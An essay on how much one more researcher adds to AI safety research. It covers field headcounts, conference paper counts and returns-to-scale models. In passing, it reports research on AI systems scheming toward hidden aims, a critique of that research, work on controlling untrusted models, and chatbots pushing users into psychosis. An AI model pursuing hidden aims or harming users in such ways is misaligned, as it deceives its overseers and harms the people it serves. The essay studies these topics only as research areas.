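# What one more researcher adds to a small field: returns to scale, recruitment and eventual size in AI safety

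## What does it mean to ask what one more researcher adds?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior its makers did not intend. The technical side includes interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model, and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. The non-technical side includes policy, governance and advocacy. According to the fullest public count, the two sides together had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in September 2025.

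One more researcher can make a measurable difference in a field of about a thousand people, though not in a profession of a million. That person can open a line of work that nobody else has time for, and can also take up much of a senior researcher's week. Funders, training programmes and people choosing a career therefore have a practical reason to ask what one more researcher adds. But "adds" has several meanings, and it is easy to estimate one quantity and then act as if it were another.

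### Average, marginal and counterfactual value

A field is all the people who work on a shared set of research problems, whoever employs them. Their effort is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among several part-time people. One FTE sustained for a year is one researcher-year.

Average value is total progress divided by the number of researchers. Marginal value is the extra progress the field makes because one more researcher joins. Suppose ten researchers together solve ten problems a year (the numbers in this and every other worked example here are stipulated). An eleventh joins and solves one problem, but two colleagues spend so much time helping that together they solve half a problem less. The field now solves 10.5 problems a year. Average value has fallen from 1 to about 0.95, while the eleventh researcher's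 marginal value is 0.5. A funder who divided last year's output by last year's headcount would have expected the newcomer to add a whole problem, and the newcomer's CV would appear to confirm this because it lists one solved problem and omits the colleagues' lost work.

Marginal value compares a field of N people with a field of N + 1. Whether a particular hire adds that extra person depends on what would have happened without the recruitment. Suppose that an organisation has one opening and that one more researcher would add 0.7 units of progress a year to the field. The recruit may take a place that someone about equally good would have filled, which is called displacement. If that person then leaves for another industry, the field is no larger than before. With an assumed 60% chance of this, the expected addition falls from 0.7 units to 0.28. If the runner-up finds another job in the field,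 the addition is still 0.7 units, because the headcount has gone up by one.

Training programmes face the same problem. A person they recruit might have entered the field without the programme, perhaps a year or two later, in which case the programme has added a year or two of work rather than a whole career.

### The returns exponent

How marginal value changes as a field grows is a question about returns to scale, and the simplest way to write it down is

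output = constant × N^β

where N is the number of researchers and β is the returns exponent. Below 1 it means diminishing returns: each newcomer adds less than the one before. Above 1 it means increasing returns. At exactly 1, ten times the people produce ten times the output.

Average value is output divided by N, which gives constant × N^(β−1). For marginal value, differentiate output with respect to N, which gives β × constant × N^(β−1). The two expressions are the same apart from the factor β, so at any size

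marginal value = β × average value.

The derivative describes the effect of a very small addition, but it closely approximates the gain from adding a whole researcher. In a field of 100 researchers with β = 0.7 and an average value of 1 per researcher, the formula gives 0.700 for the next researcher, and the exact gain is 0.699.

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^β, which is 1.62 when β is 0.7 and 2.30 when β is 1.2. The table shows a hypothetical field that starts with 100 researchers and 100 units of output a year.

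| β | Added by the 101st researcher | Output with 200 researchers | Average value at 200 | Added by the 201st researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 162 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 230 | 1.15 | 1.38 |

Even with β at 0.7, the 201st researcher adds more than half of what an average member of the original hundred produced. Diminishing returns are a reason to expect less from a newcomer, and how much less depends on the exponent β.

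The formula is crude in three ways that matter later. It treats researchers as interchangeable. It puts skill, money and computing power into the constant, so if those rise along with N, anyone who fits the curve to real data will credit the added researchers with output that came from the other inputs. And a single exponent cannot describe a field that has increasing returns while it is tiny and diminishing returns once it is large, which is a plausible pattern.

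The headcount, N, matters because anyone who has estimated β and how much the field achieves in a year still has to divide by N to get the value of one more researcher. If the true N is twice the counted one, the average and marginal researcher each achieve half as much as supposed.

### How many people there are

The 1,100 comes from two lists of organisations, one technical and one non-technical. Their author searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that gathers material from the web, then visited the organisations' websites. The author estimated each organisation's FTEs after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent output, and describes the estimates as intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, of whom 620 work at organisations that are still active. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. These totals round to 600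 and 500. In 2022 the same author estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

Most of the technical organisations are very small. On the list, more than half have five or fewer full-time equivalent staff, though the UK's AI Security Institute has 50 and Anthropic has 40.

An exponential curve fitted to the technical list rises by 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. The two totals, 400 and then 1,100 three years later, suggest much faster growth of about 40% a year. Over those three years, technical FTEs doubled (26% a year) and non-technical FTEs rose fivefold (71% a year), so most of the gap comes from non-technical FTEs.

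Much of the apparent growth comes from recounting organisations that already existed. Organisations that existed in 2022 hold about 290 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on the new list, nearly three times the earlier count for the whole non-technical field. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both date from 2018 or earlier and have 15 FTEs each. These organisations have probably hired since 2022, but they are unlikely to have tripled in size across the board. Some of the growth is real, however. The number of researchers who label themselves with "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between the two counts, although some existing researchers may have adopted the label because it became fashionable.

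The opening dates on the lists give a rough lower bound on growth. If every organisation had started with its 2025 staff, the field would have had about 700 FTEs in 2022, rather than the 400 in the first count, and would have grown by about 17% a year since. That rate must be too low if the older organisations made any net hires in those three years, while 40% is too high because the first count missed people. The true rate for these organisations is probably between 17% and 40%, and the lists don't narrow that range much.

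The fitted 21% rests on the same assumption as the lower bound, so it has the same weakness. Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs on the list, so the curve counts 30 people doing safety research there in 2010. The curve shows about 50 people in the field in 2015. Someone who was around then objected that there were at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was, so technical FTEs have probably grown faster than 21% a year.

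80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, reached the same total as the 2022 count at around the same time. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* puts about 400 people (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000) in direct work on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, three quarters of them in technical research. It adds about 800 people in complementary roles, though 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain about that figure. The top of the interval for direct work is close to the 2025 total, so we can't be sure from the totals alone that the field grew much.

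### What the count leaves out

The most substantial objection to the 2025 count came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who objected that it measures how many people work at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations, rather than how many people work on AI safety. Many academics do AI safety work without calling it that. The count also omits many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label, and American university initiatives that go by the name "responsible AI". Even for the researcher's own centre, it listed 10 FTEs, while the researcher estimated about 18 technical FTEs.

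Other errors make the count too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The author called this a mistake and promised to delete a row. A second version of the count has 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620.

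The author conceded the main point, agreeing that the total is a proxy and does not count someone who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary model testing. The author suggested that an "other" category might help. The author also explained that the figures for large companies were low because the count had tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety, and granted that this could miss many staff who contribute occasionally.

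Another reader noticed that the new data revise the counts for past years consistently upward. For 2016 they show more than 100 technical researchers, where the 2022 count had fewer than 50. If every recount finds people who had been there for years, today's total is probably too low as well, and the reader suggested that the shortfall might be 50 to 100%. The author offered two explanations. The new list includes organisations that the old one missed, which supports the reader's suspicion. It also assigns each organisation its present staff in every past year, which inflates the 2016 figure but doesn't affect the 2025 one. Because the 2016 figure is the sum of ten organisations at their 2025 size, the second explanation must account for a fair share of the revision. The revisions alone therefore don't establish a shortfall of 50 to 100%, and the academics and the Chinese groups are better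 evidence for it.

One reader thought the last data points looked less like an exponential than like the upper part of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The difference matters because in a field that is approaching a limit, an early recruit may only bring forward growth that was coming anyway. The author answered that the count stopped in September, before all of the year's new organisations existed or had been noticed. That is plausible, since the technical list has five organisations from 2025, with 24 FTEs, against fifteen from 2024, with 83. But even a full year of data could not settle the dispute, because the count gives each organisation the same staff from its first year onward, so only organisations opening or closing can change the curve's shape. It would have looked the same if Anthropic had doubled its safety staff in 2025 or stopped hiring altogether.

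### Safety papers at the machine-learning conferences

Counting papers avoids relying on how researchers label themselves. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A group of researchers used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, and it labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as being about AI safety.

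| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | As a share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the yearly number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while the headcount nearly tripled. With those two ratios, the formula gives a β of about 2.7. That estimate is not credible, because most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the organisations that the headcount covers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders that the group tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the group could obtain had such a link, or about one in six. That share is a lower bound, but the group estimates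 that it missed only around a tenth of the links, which is too few to change the conclusion.

It is less certain how much of this growth is new safety research. The conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2022. The line between safety and neighbouring topics such as truthfulness or fairness is also fuzzy, and authors may have started to call robustness papers safety papers once safety gained standing. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted, has only 9, because researchers there tend to publish preprints, reports and blog posts. The count therefore leaves out some of the work that the dedicated organisations care about most, and includes some that they might not consider part of their field.

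The definition above does not depend on employer, so the outside academics belong to the field. Nobody knows how many FTEs they add up to. Some of them will have written a single safety paper between other projects.

Whether a field is small also depends on what it is compared with. The number of distinct authors at NeurIPS alone rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which draws on research by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang at Carnegie China. That is about forty NeurIPS authors for each technical safety FTE, though the ratio is only a rough guide because authors are not FTEs. Growth rates are a fairer comparison. NeurIPS authors increased by about 39% a year, so the safety organisations at best kept pace with machine learning as a whole and, if recounting explains much of their rise, fell behind. Readers of the 2025 count also made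 comparisons with more distant fields, such as green jobs in Britain, which had roughly 690,900 FTEs in 2023. The count's author replied that the Apollo programme took some 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one, Newton. That reply seems right, because the size of one field doesn't show how large another should be.

### Safety staff inside the AI companies

The counts differ most for the companies that build the leading models. The September 2025 lists give Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, with 10 more in governance at each of DeepMind and OpenAI, for a total of 105. Half a year later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published a much higher count of 373 and still thought it alarmingly low. At Olson's request, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news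 articles for people in safety work at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, and 119 of the 373 safety staff were at Anthropic. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the details.

Much of the gap between 105 and 373 comes from different definitions of who counts. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who report flaws for a reward. It also covered xAI, which the 2025 lists leave out. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none would supply a better one; xAI did not answer. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates"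 the number of people whose job is reducing risk. Nobody outside the company can check that, but it is hard to separate safety staff from product staff, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product work.

The next count of this kind will be harder to make, because job titles will be a poorer guide to who does what once safety and research staff share a department. In July 2026, four months after Olson's column, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the merger as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams.

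No newer census of the whole field seems to exist. In April 2026, a field-builder (someone whose work is to attract, train or support researchers) gathered the public material on hiring in AI safety and noted that nobody had published a reliable headcount for that year, even though fellowships alone expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Replacing the 105 company staff on the 2025 lists with Glass.ai's 373 brings the total to nearly 1,400, but this mixes two dates and two definitions and still leaves out the uncounted academics. A true figure of 2,000 or more would not be surprising. For a given amount of progress, a headcount of 2,000 instead of 1,100 would cut the value of the average researcher nearly in half, and for any given β the value of one more researcher would fall in the same proportion.

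## Why might each newcomer add less than the last?

How far a newcomer's value falls below the average depends on β, and there are two main reasons to expect β to be below 1. First, researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining problems get harder as the field's total past work grows. Second, people who work at the same time get in each other's way, for instance by making the same discovery twice, and this duplication increases with the number of people currently working.

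### One problem of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt starts with a single problem of difficulty D. He assumes that researchers solve it once they have spent D units of effort on it, and that any less effort produces nothing. He has in mind one-off questions, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values, where nobody knows D to within a factor of ten.

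Someone that ignorant has little reason to think D more likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years than between 10,000 and 20,000. A log-uniform prior expresses this. It is a probability distribution, held before work begins, that gives every doubling of effort the same probability between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that z researcher-years will be enough is then

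chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling total effort, z, adds ln 2 to the numerator whatever the value of z, so each doubling adds the same chance of success, which means returns are logarithmic. The chance added by one more researcher-year is the derivative with respect to z, 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which halves whenever z doubles.

Both formulas give chances as they look before anyone starts. If researchers have spent z without success, D must be greater than z, so we discard the part of the distribution below z and scale up the rest until it sums to 1:

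chance that doubling the effort solves the problem = ln 2 / ln(y/z)

chance from one further researcher-year = 1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

The result doesn't depend on the lower limit x. Suppose, for illustration, that the difficulty could be anything up to 1,000,000 researcher-years and that the field has spent 5,000 without success. Then y/z is 200, and its natural logarithm is about 5.3. Doubling the effort gives a 0.69/5.3, or about 13%, chance of success. One more researcher-year gives a chance of 1/(5,000 × 5.3), or about 1 in 26,500. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of past effort.

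| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that doubling the effort solves it | Chance from one further researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 5,000 | 13% | 1 in 26,500 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 1 in 46,000 |
| 50,000 | 23% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 1 in 230,000 |

The middle column rises because each failure brings the field closer to the upper limit, where success is certain by assumption. But each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, so the chance of success per researcher-year keeps falling throughout the table.

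Nobody knows the upper limit, but raising it a hundredfold, to 100 million researcher-years, only roughly halves the estimates, from 13% to 7% and from 1 in 26,500 to about 1 in 49,500. The Global Priorities Project essay also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives a chance of α/z for the next unit of effort, where α sets how quickly the probability of very high difficulties falls. Under both distributions, the chance is proportional to 1/z. Both also assume that the problem has a solution. When a reader pointed this out, Cotton-Barratt replied that one can multiply by the probability that it does, so at even odds the 13% becomes 6.5%.

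### Accumulated effort and headcount

The z in these formulas is the total effort researchers have ever put into the problem. Suppose two fields each employ 1,000 people, but one has 5,000 researcher-years behind it and the other has 50,000. A newcomer to the first field adds nearly six times as much as a newcomer to the second.

Doubling the headcount for a year therefore falls well short of doubling the total effort to date. In the example, 1,000 researchers working for one year would raise the total from 5,000 to 6,000 researcher-years and have a 3.4% chance of success. With 2,000 researchers, the total would reach 7,000 and the chance would be 6.4%. Doubling the staff multiplies the chance by 1.85, which corresponds to a β of about 0.88 for that year. In a young field that is hiring quickly, a recruit can add nearly as much as the average colleague does that year but far less than the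 pioneers did.

The stipulated 5,000 researcher-years is about right for AI safety. A field that has grown steadily to 1,100 FTEs has accumulated about 3,300 researcher-years if it grew by 40% a year and about 7,000 if it grew by 17%, the two ends of the plausible range of growth rates for the dedicated organisations. Including the uncounted academics would raise these totals. The upper limit of a million is only a guess.

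### A field of many problems

With a single all-or-nothing problem, returns can be logarithmic only in expectation, because the actual record would show no progress for years and then a solution. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a field with many separate problems can also show logarithmic returns in its actual record. He assumes that the problems are one-off and not too similar, that their difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable. He also assumes that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

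In a hypothetical field with thirty problems, each worth one unit of benefit, ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, they have 10 units of benefit after 10 researcher-years, 20 after 110 and 30 after 1,110. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort adds the same benefit.

Researchers who also know what each solution is worth will take the problems in order of promise, meaning benefit per unit of effort. As long as difficulties vary much more than benefits do, promise will also spread over several orders of magnitude, with a similar total benefit in each, and the same argument applies. Researchers who know nothing about the problems might divide their effort equally among them. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rose from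 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal value of effort fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

The slower decline occurs because, as researchers finish problems, they divide their effort among fewer remaining ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, because researchers usually find more questions as a field grows. Real researchers know something about their problems but not everything, so he expects returns to be roughly logarithmic through the middle of a field's life and to fit that pattern less well at the beginning and end.

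For AI safety, the doubtful assumption is that a problem's value is unrelated to its difficulty. The easy problems may be faults in today's models, while the hard ones may concern systems that matter far more. Suppose that in the thirty-problem field each tenfold rise in difficulty also doubles the value of a solution. As researchers move on to harder problems, the benefit per researcher-year then falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04, instead of from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. Newcomers still add less than their predecessors, but the last group of problems yields four times as much per researcher-year as it would under the logarithmic rule.

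### Does the pattern appear in data?

In *Part 4* of the same series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls the pattern the law of logarithmic returns. If the law holds, a field should progress steadily when the resources going into it grow exponentially. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a constant rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, and he inferred logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly level while spending on them has risen exponentially.

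His other examples support logarithmic returns less directly. Each time an industry's output doubles, its unit costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage. This follows from logarithmic returns if the effort put into learning is proportional to production and if separate improvements multiply each other's effects. Cotton-Barratt finds both assumptions plausible. He also cites the roughly logarithmic relation between people's consumption and their quality of life, but this has little to do with research.

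Other explanations remain possible. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how much of the slowdown in drug discovery comes from running out of easy targets. He also reports a finding by Roland Wagner-Döbler that fits the logarithmic law only in mature fields. In those fields, the number of first-rate contributors rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in young fields it rises with the square root. A square root corresponds to a β of 0.5, so doubling the field would raise its output by 41%. If AI safety counts as young, the square root may be a better guide than the logarithm, though the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

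### Duplication and the exhaustion of easy ideas

The economist Charles Jones gives duplication and exhaustion separate exponents in what economists call the idea production function:

growth of ideas = θ × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. L is the number of researchers at work, A is the stock of ideas they already have, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers find twice the ideas in a year. If λ is 0.75, they find only 1.68 times as many, because some of them repeat each other's work or because the extra recruits are less able. Within a single year, while A hardly changes, λ plays the same role as β. When λ is below 1, the same number of researcher-years also yields fewer ideas if the work is done in less time. With λ at 0.75 and nothing else changing, 1,000 researchers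 working for ten years would find 1.8 times as many ideas as 10,000 researchers working for one year.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, because the easy ideas are running out. If it is zero, past discoveries make no difference. If it is positive, they help, because researchers can use old results as tools. If it is exactly 1, they help enough for a constant number of researchers to keep the stock of ideas growing by a constant percentage every year.

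If λ is 1 and φ is below 1, the stock of ideas eventually grows in proportion to accumulated effort raised to the power 1/(1−φ). When φ is −1, for example, the stock grows with the square root of accumulated effort. For any φ below 1, each doubling of accumulated effort multiplies the stock by the same factor, so returns are logarithmic if progress is measured in percentages.

The best-known attempt to measure any of this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which tests whether a constant number of researchers sustains constant percentage growth. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers.

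The main case studied was computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers has risen by a factor of 18. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of adding up the industry's research spending give factors between 8 and 26. Productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields and for deaths from cancer and heart disease. In a sample of firms, it fell about 10% a year on average, and it declined at more than 85% of them.

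Progress might still hold up if new fields replaced exhausted ones, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines the whole American economy. It measures research output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

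Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main calculations. They argue that measuring research effort using wages already gives less weight to less able recruits, and that there is no agreement on another value of λ. Setting λ at 0.75 would reduce the 18-fold rise in chip research to an effective rise of about 8.7-fold. Research productivity would still decline, but by less.

A more serious objection is to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, as something that raises output by a fixed percentage. They acknowledge that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, recalculates the chip case with ideas that each add a fixed number of transistors. By this measure, the yearly addition grew more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and research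 productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The paper also objects that the definition changes between cases. The medical calculations use years of life saved, a fixed amount, while the crop calculations use percentages even though yields grew in a straight line.

The objection applies more to the paper's title than to its calculations. With λ at 1, both results for chips correspond to a φ of about 0.8. Each past advance made it easier to add another transistor, but not easy enough for a constant staff to keep doubling the total every two years. Whether that counts as diminishing returns depends on whether one values transistors or doublings. In AI safety, the output that matters most is a lower probability of catastrophe. That probability cannot fall below zero, so returns on this measure must eventually diminish, even if new ideas remain easy to find.

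These figures are also averages over decades in which L and A rose together, so they can't separate the effect of one more chip researcher in 2014 from the effect of everything the industry had already discovered. Separating the two requires cases where a field gained or lost people for reasons unrelated to its progress.

### Dividing the total by the headcount

A person considering a career in AI safety once published a table estimating the value of such a career. They assumed that, in the scenarios where safety work mattered, the alignment research community had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen. They divided this chance by the expected number of people in the field and treated the result as one person's impact.

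A commenter pointed out that this gives the average value, not the marginal value. A community of 500 surely has more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000, so the second 500 people add less than the first. The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of accumulated effort, adjusted for quality. The table's author agreed and added a correction that makes each additional person contribute a fixed percentage less than the one before. That percentage comes from an estimate of how much would be lost if the community were half its size.

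Hypothetical numbers show the size of the error. Suppose a community of 1,000 has a 10% chance, an average of 1 in 10,000 per person, and 500 people would have had a 7% chance. Under logarithmic returns, the last doubling added three percentage points and the next person adds about 1 in 23,000. A constant exponent β gives about 1 in 19,000, and the author's kind of correction gives about 1 in 26,000. On all three curves, the next person adds between 38% and 51% of the average. The estimated chance for a community half the size matters more here than the choice of curve.

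Dividing can also understate the marginal value. In the earlier example, the next 5,000 researcher-years have a combined 13% chance of success, an average of 1 in 38,000 each, but the first of them has a 1 in 26,500 chance.

Another reader thought the correction was a quibble, because nobody knows how progress really depends on talent, and returns may well increase over some ranges. That is a fair reason not to trust any of these curves in detail, but it doesn't support the original division, which is right only if returns are exactly constant.

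### Where the logarithmic argument fails

If the problem must be solved by a hard deadline, the value of an extra researcher-year depends on the total the field will have spent by then. Suppose that the field has spent 5,000 researcher-years, that it will have spent 20,000 by the deadline, and that the upper limit is still a million. An extra researcher-year now makes the difference only if the difficulty lies just above 20,000. If the problem is easier than that, the field will solve it in time anyway, and if it is much harder, one more year won't be enough. The extra year adds 1 in 106,000 to the chance of meeting the deadline, a quarter of the 1 in 26,500 calculated from the present total. If the deadline comes when the total is only 6,000, the extra year adds 1 in 32,000. A nearer deadline therefore makes a researcher-year worth more, provided the work arrives in time, which it won't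 if the recruit needs three years of training and the deadline is two years away.

The argument also fails when people have a good idea of how hard the problem is. When Covid appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine against it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have made and delivered billions of doses, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The Global Priorities Project essay describes a related case in which a slow but reliable method is known to work at a cost of 100,000, and the only uncertainty is whether someone will find a quicker one.

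Such knowledge can make a later researcher-year worth more than an earlier one. Suppose half of the probability in the earlier example is moved into a band between 90,000 and 110,000 researcher-years and spread evenly. At 5,000, one more researcher-year has a chance of about 1 in 53,000. The chance falls to about 1 in 690,000 just below 90,000, then jumps to 1 in 28,000 inside the band.

One thing that can make returns rise for a long time is a set of problems whose solutions are useful only together. Suppose that success requires solving eight independent problems, each with a log-uniform difficulty between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that the field divides its effort equally. After 10 researcher-years on each problem, the chance of having solved any particular one is 1/6, but the chance of having solved all eight is 1 in 1.7 million. After 1,000 on each, the chance of having solved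 all eight is 1 in 256. As seen from the start, the value of one more researcher-year keeps rising until the field has spent about 1,100 on each problem, or nearly 9,000 in all. This effect depends on the problems being comparably uncertain. If one of them contains nearly all the difficulty, the field in effect faces a single problem.

Total effort may be the wrong measure when each problem must be solved before work on the next can begin. If five such steps each take at least two years, however many people work on them, the field needs at least ten years, and no amount of hiring will meet a deadline eight years away. Even without a deadline, a step may have useful work for only twenty people, in which case a twenty-first adds nothing until the next step begins.

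## When does a newcomer make the others more productive?

Researchers use each other's results, catch each other's mistakes and share equipment. The arguments for diminishing returns consider only how they compete for a limited stock of discoveries. If a newcomer raises colleagues' output by enough, their marginal value is above the average and β is above 1. Nobody has measured how large the AI safety field can get before these gains fade, so the sizes suggested below are rough estimates.

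### Sources of increasing returns

The most familiar way a newcomer makes others more productive is through division of labour. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks takes someone who knows network security, someone who can build the test environment and someone who can tell a real difference from chance. An organisation with five or fewer staff will struggle to cover all three, and more than half of those on the 2025 technical list are that small. Within an organisation, this gain should fade at a few dozen people, once each role is a full-time job. It lasts longer across the field, because a specialty that makes up 1% of the field's work can occupy one person full-time in a field of 100, but one that makes up 0.1% needs a field of 1,000.

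Criticism and replication need people who had no part in the original work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with the failed research on ape language fifty years ago. The paper points out that a small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and that they already expected very powerful AI soon, so they may read too much into ambiguous results. A newcomer who shows that a well-known result is wrong saves the time of everyone who would have built on it. Once two or three independent teams can check each important claim, another team adds less. Reaching that point on twenty topics, with three teams of five on each, takes 300 people. Independence matters as much as the number, however, because 300 people who trained together may all miss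 the same mistake.

Shared tools and benchmarks take about the same work however many people use them. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary overview of the field, a computing cluster run by the Center for AI Safety supported 77 safety papers in 2024, though some of those papers would surely have appeared without it. Suppose two people in a field work full-time on a tool that raises everyone else's output by 5%. The tool lowers total output in a field of 20 and breaks even in a field of 42. The net gain is 2.9% with 100 researchers, 4.3% with 300 and 4.8% with 1,000, so growth beyond a few hundred people adds little to the percentage gain from this one tool.

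New research agendas give other people something definite to work on. *the role of academia in ai safety* argues that vague problem statements may keep out excellent researchers who already think the problem is important. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, is a more definite agenda, and it has spread. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for advisers had pushed some academic language researchers to take it up. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided", and some language researchers complain that the newcomers reinvent existing methods. An agenda that attracts people to the wrong problem makes them less productive. Even good agendas eventually compete for staff. If each needs twenty people for a fair test, the roughly 600 full-time-equivalent technical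 staff on the 2025 list can test thirty at once, and a thirty-first would take people from the others.

Legitimacy can open universities and funders to everyone who comes later. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A few respected professors can probably do more here than hundreds of junior recruits, but the gain fades once departments accept the subject. That has largely happened in machine learning, judging by the rise in safety papers at the main conferences. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that academic-style safety research then becomes less neglected, so adding more of it is less valuable. Public funders have been slower to accept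 the subject. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so a respected newcomer might still help others get funding there.

### Kenna and Berche's model of research groups

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, try to measure how much researchers gain from having colleagues. They assume that a group's strength comes from its members and from the links between them. A group of N people has N(N−1)/2 possible two-way links, because each of N people can pair with N−1 others and this counts every pair twice. If a is the average strength of a member and b the average strength of a link, then

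strength of the group = aN + bN(N−1)/2

quality, or strength per person = a + b(N−1)/2.

Quality therefore rises linearly with group size up to an upper critical size, N_c. Because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, a group larger than N_c splits into subgroups, and quality then rises much more slowly or not at all.

Suppose that a is 12, b is 4 and the upper critical size is 12. A group of ten has a quality of 30 and a strength of 300. An eleventh member raises the quality to 32 and the strength to 352, a gain of 52. The newcomer accounts for 32 of that, and the other 20 comes from the ten existing members, who each gain 2. A newcomer adds only 24 to a group of three, which has fewer people to benefit, and 34 to a group of twenty, whose quality has stopped rising.

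The lower critical size is the size above which a small group gains more from a newcomer than a large group would. If quality below N_c is p + qN, strength is pN + qN², and a newcomer adds about p + 2qN. If quality is flat above N_c, a newcomer to a large group adds p + qN_c. The two gains are equal when N is N_c/2, which is 6 in the example. Kenna and Berche call this size the critical mass and describe smaller groups as vulnerable to extinction. The derivation does not support that description, because it only compares where new staff would add more strength and does not model whether groups survive.

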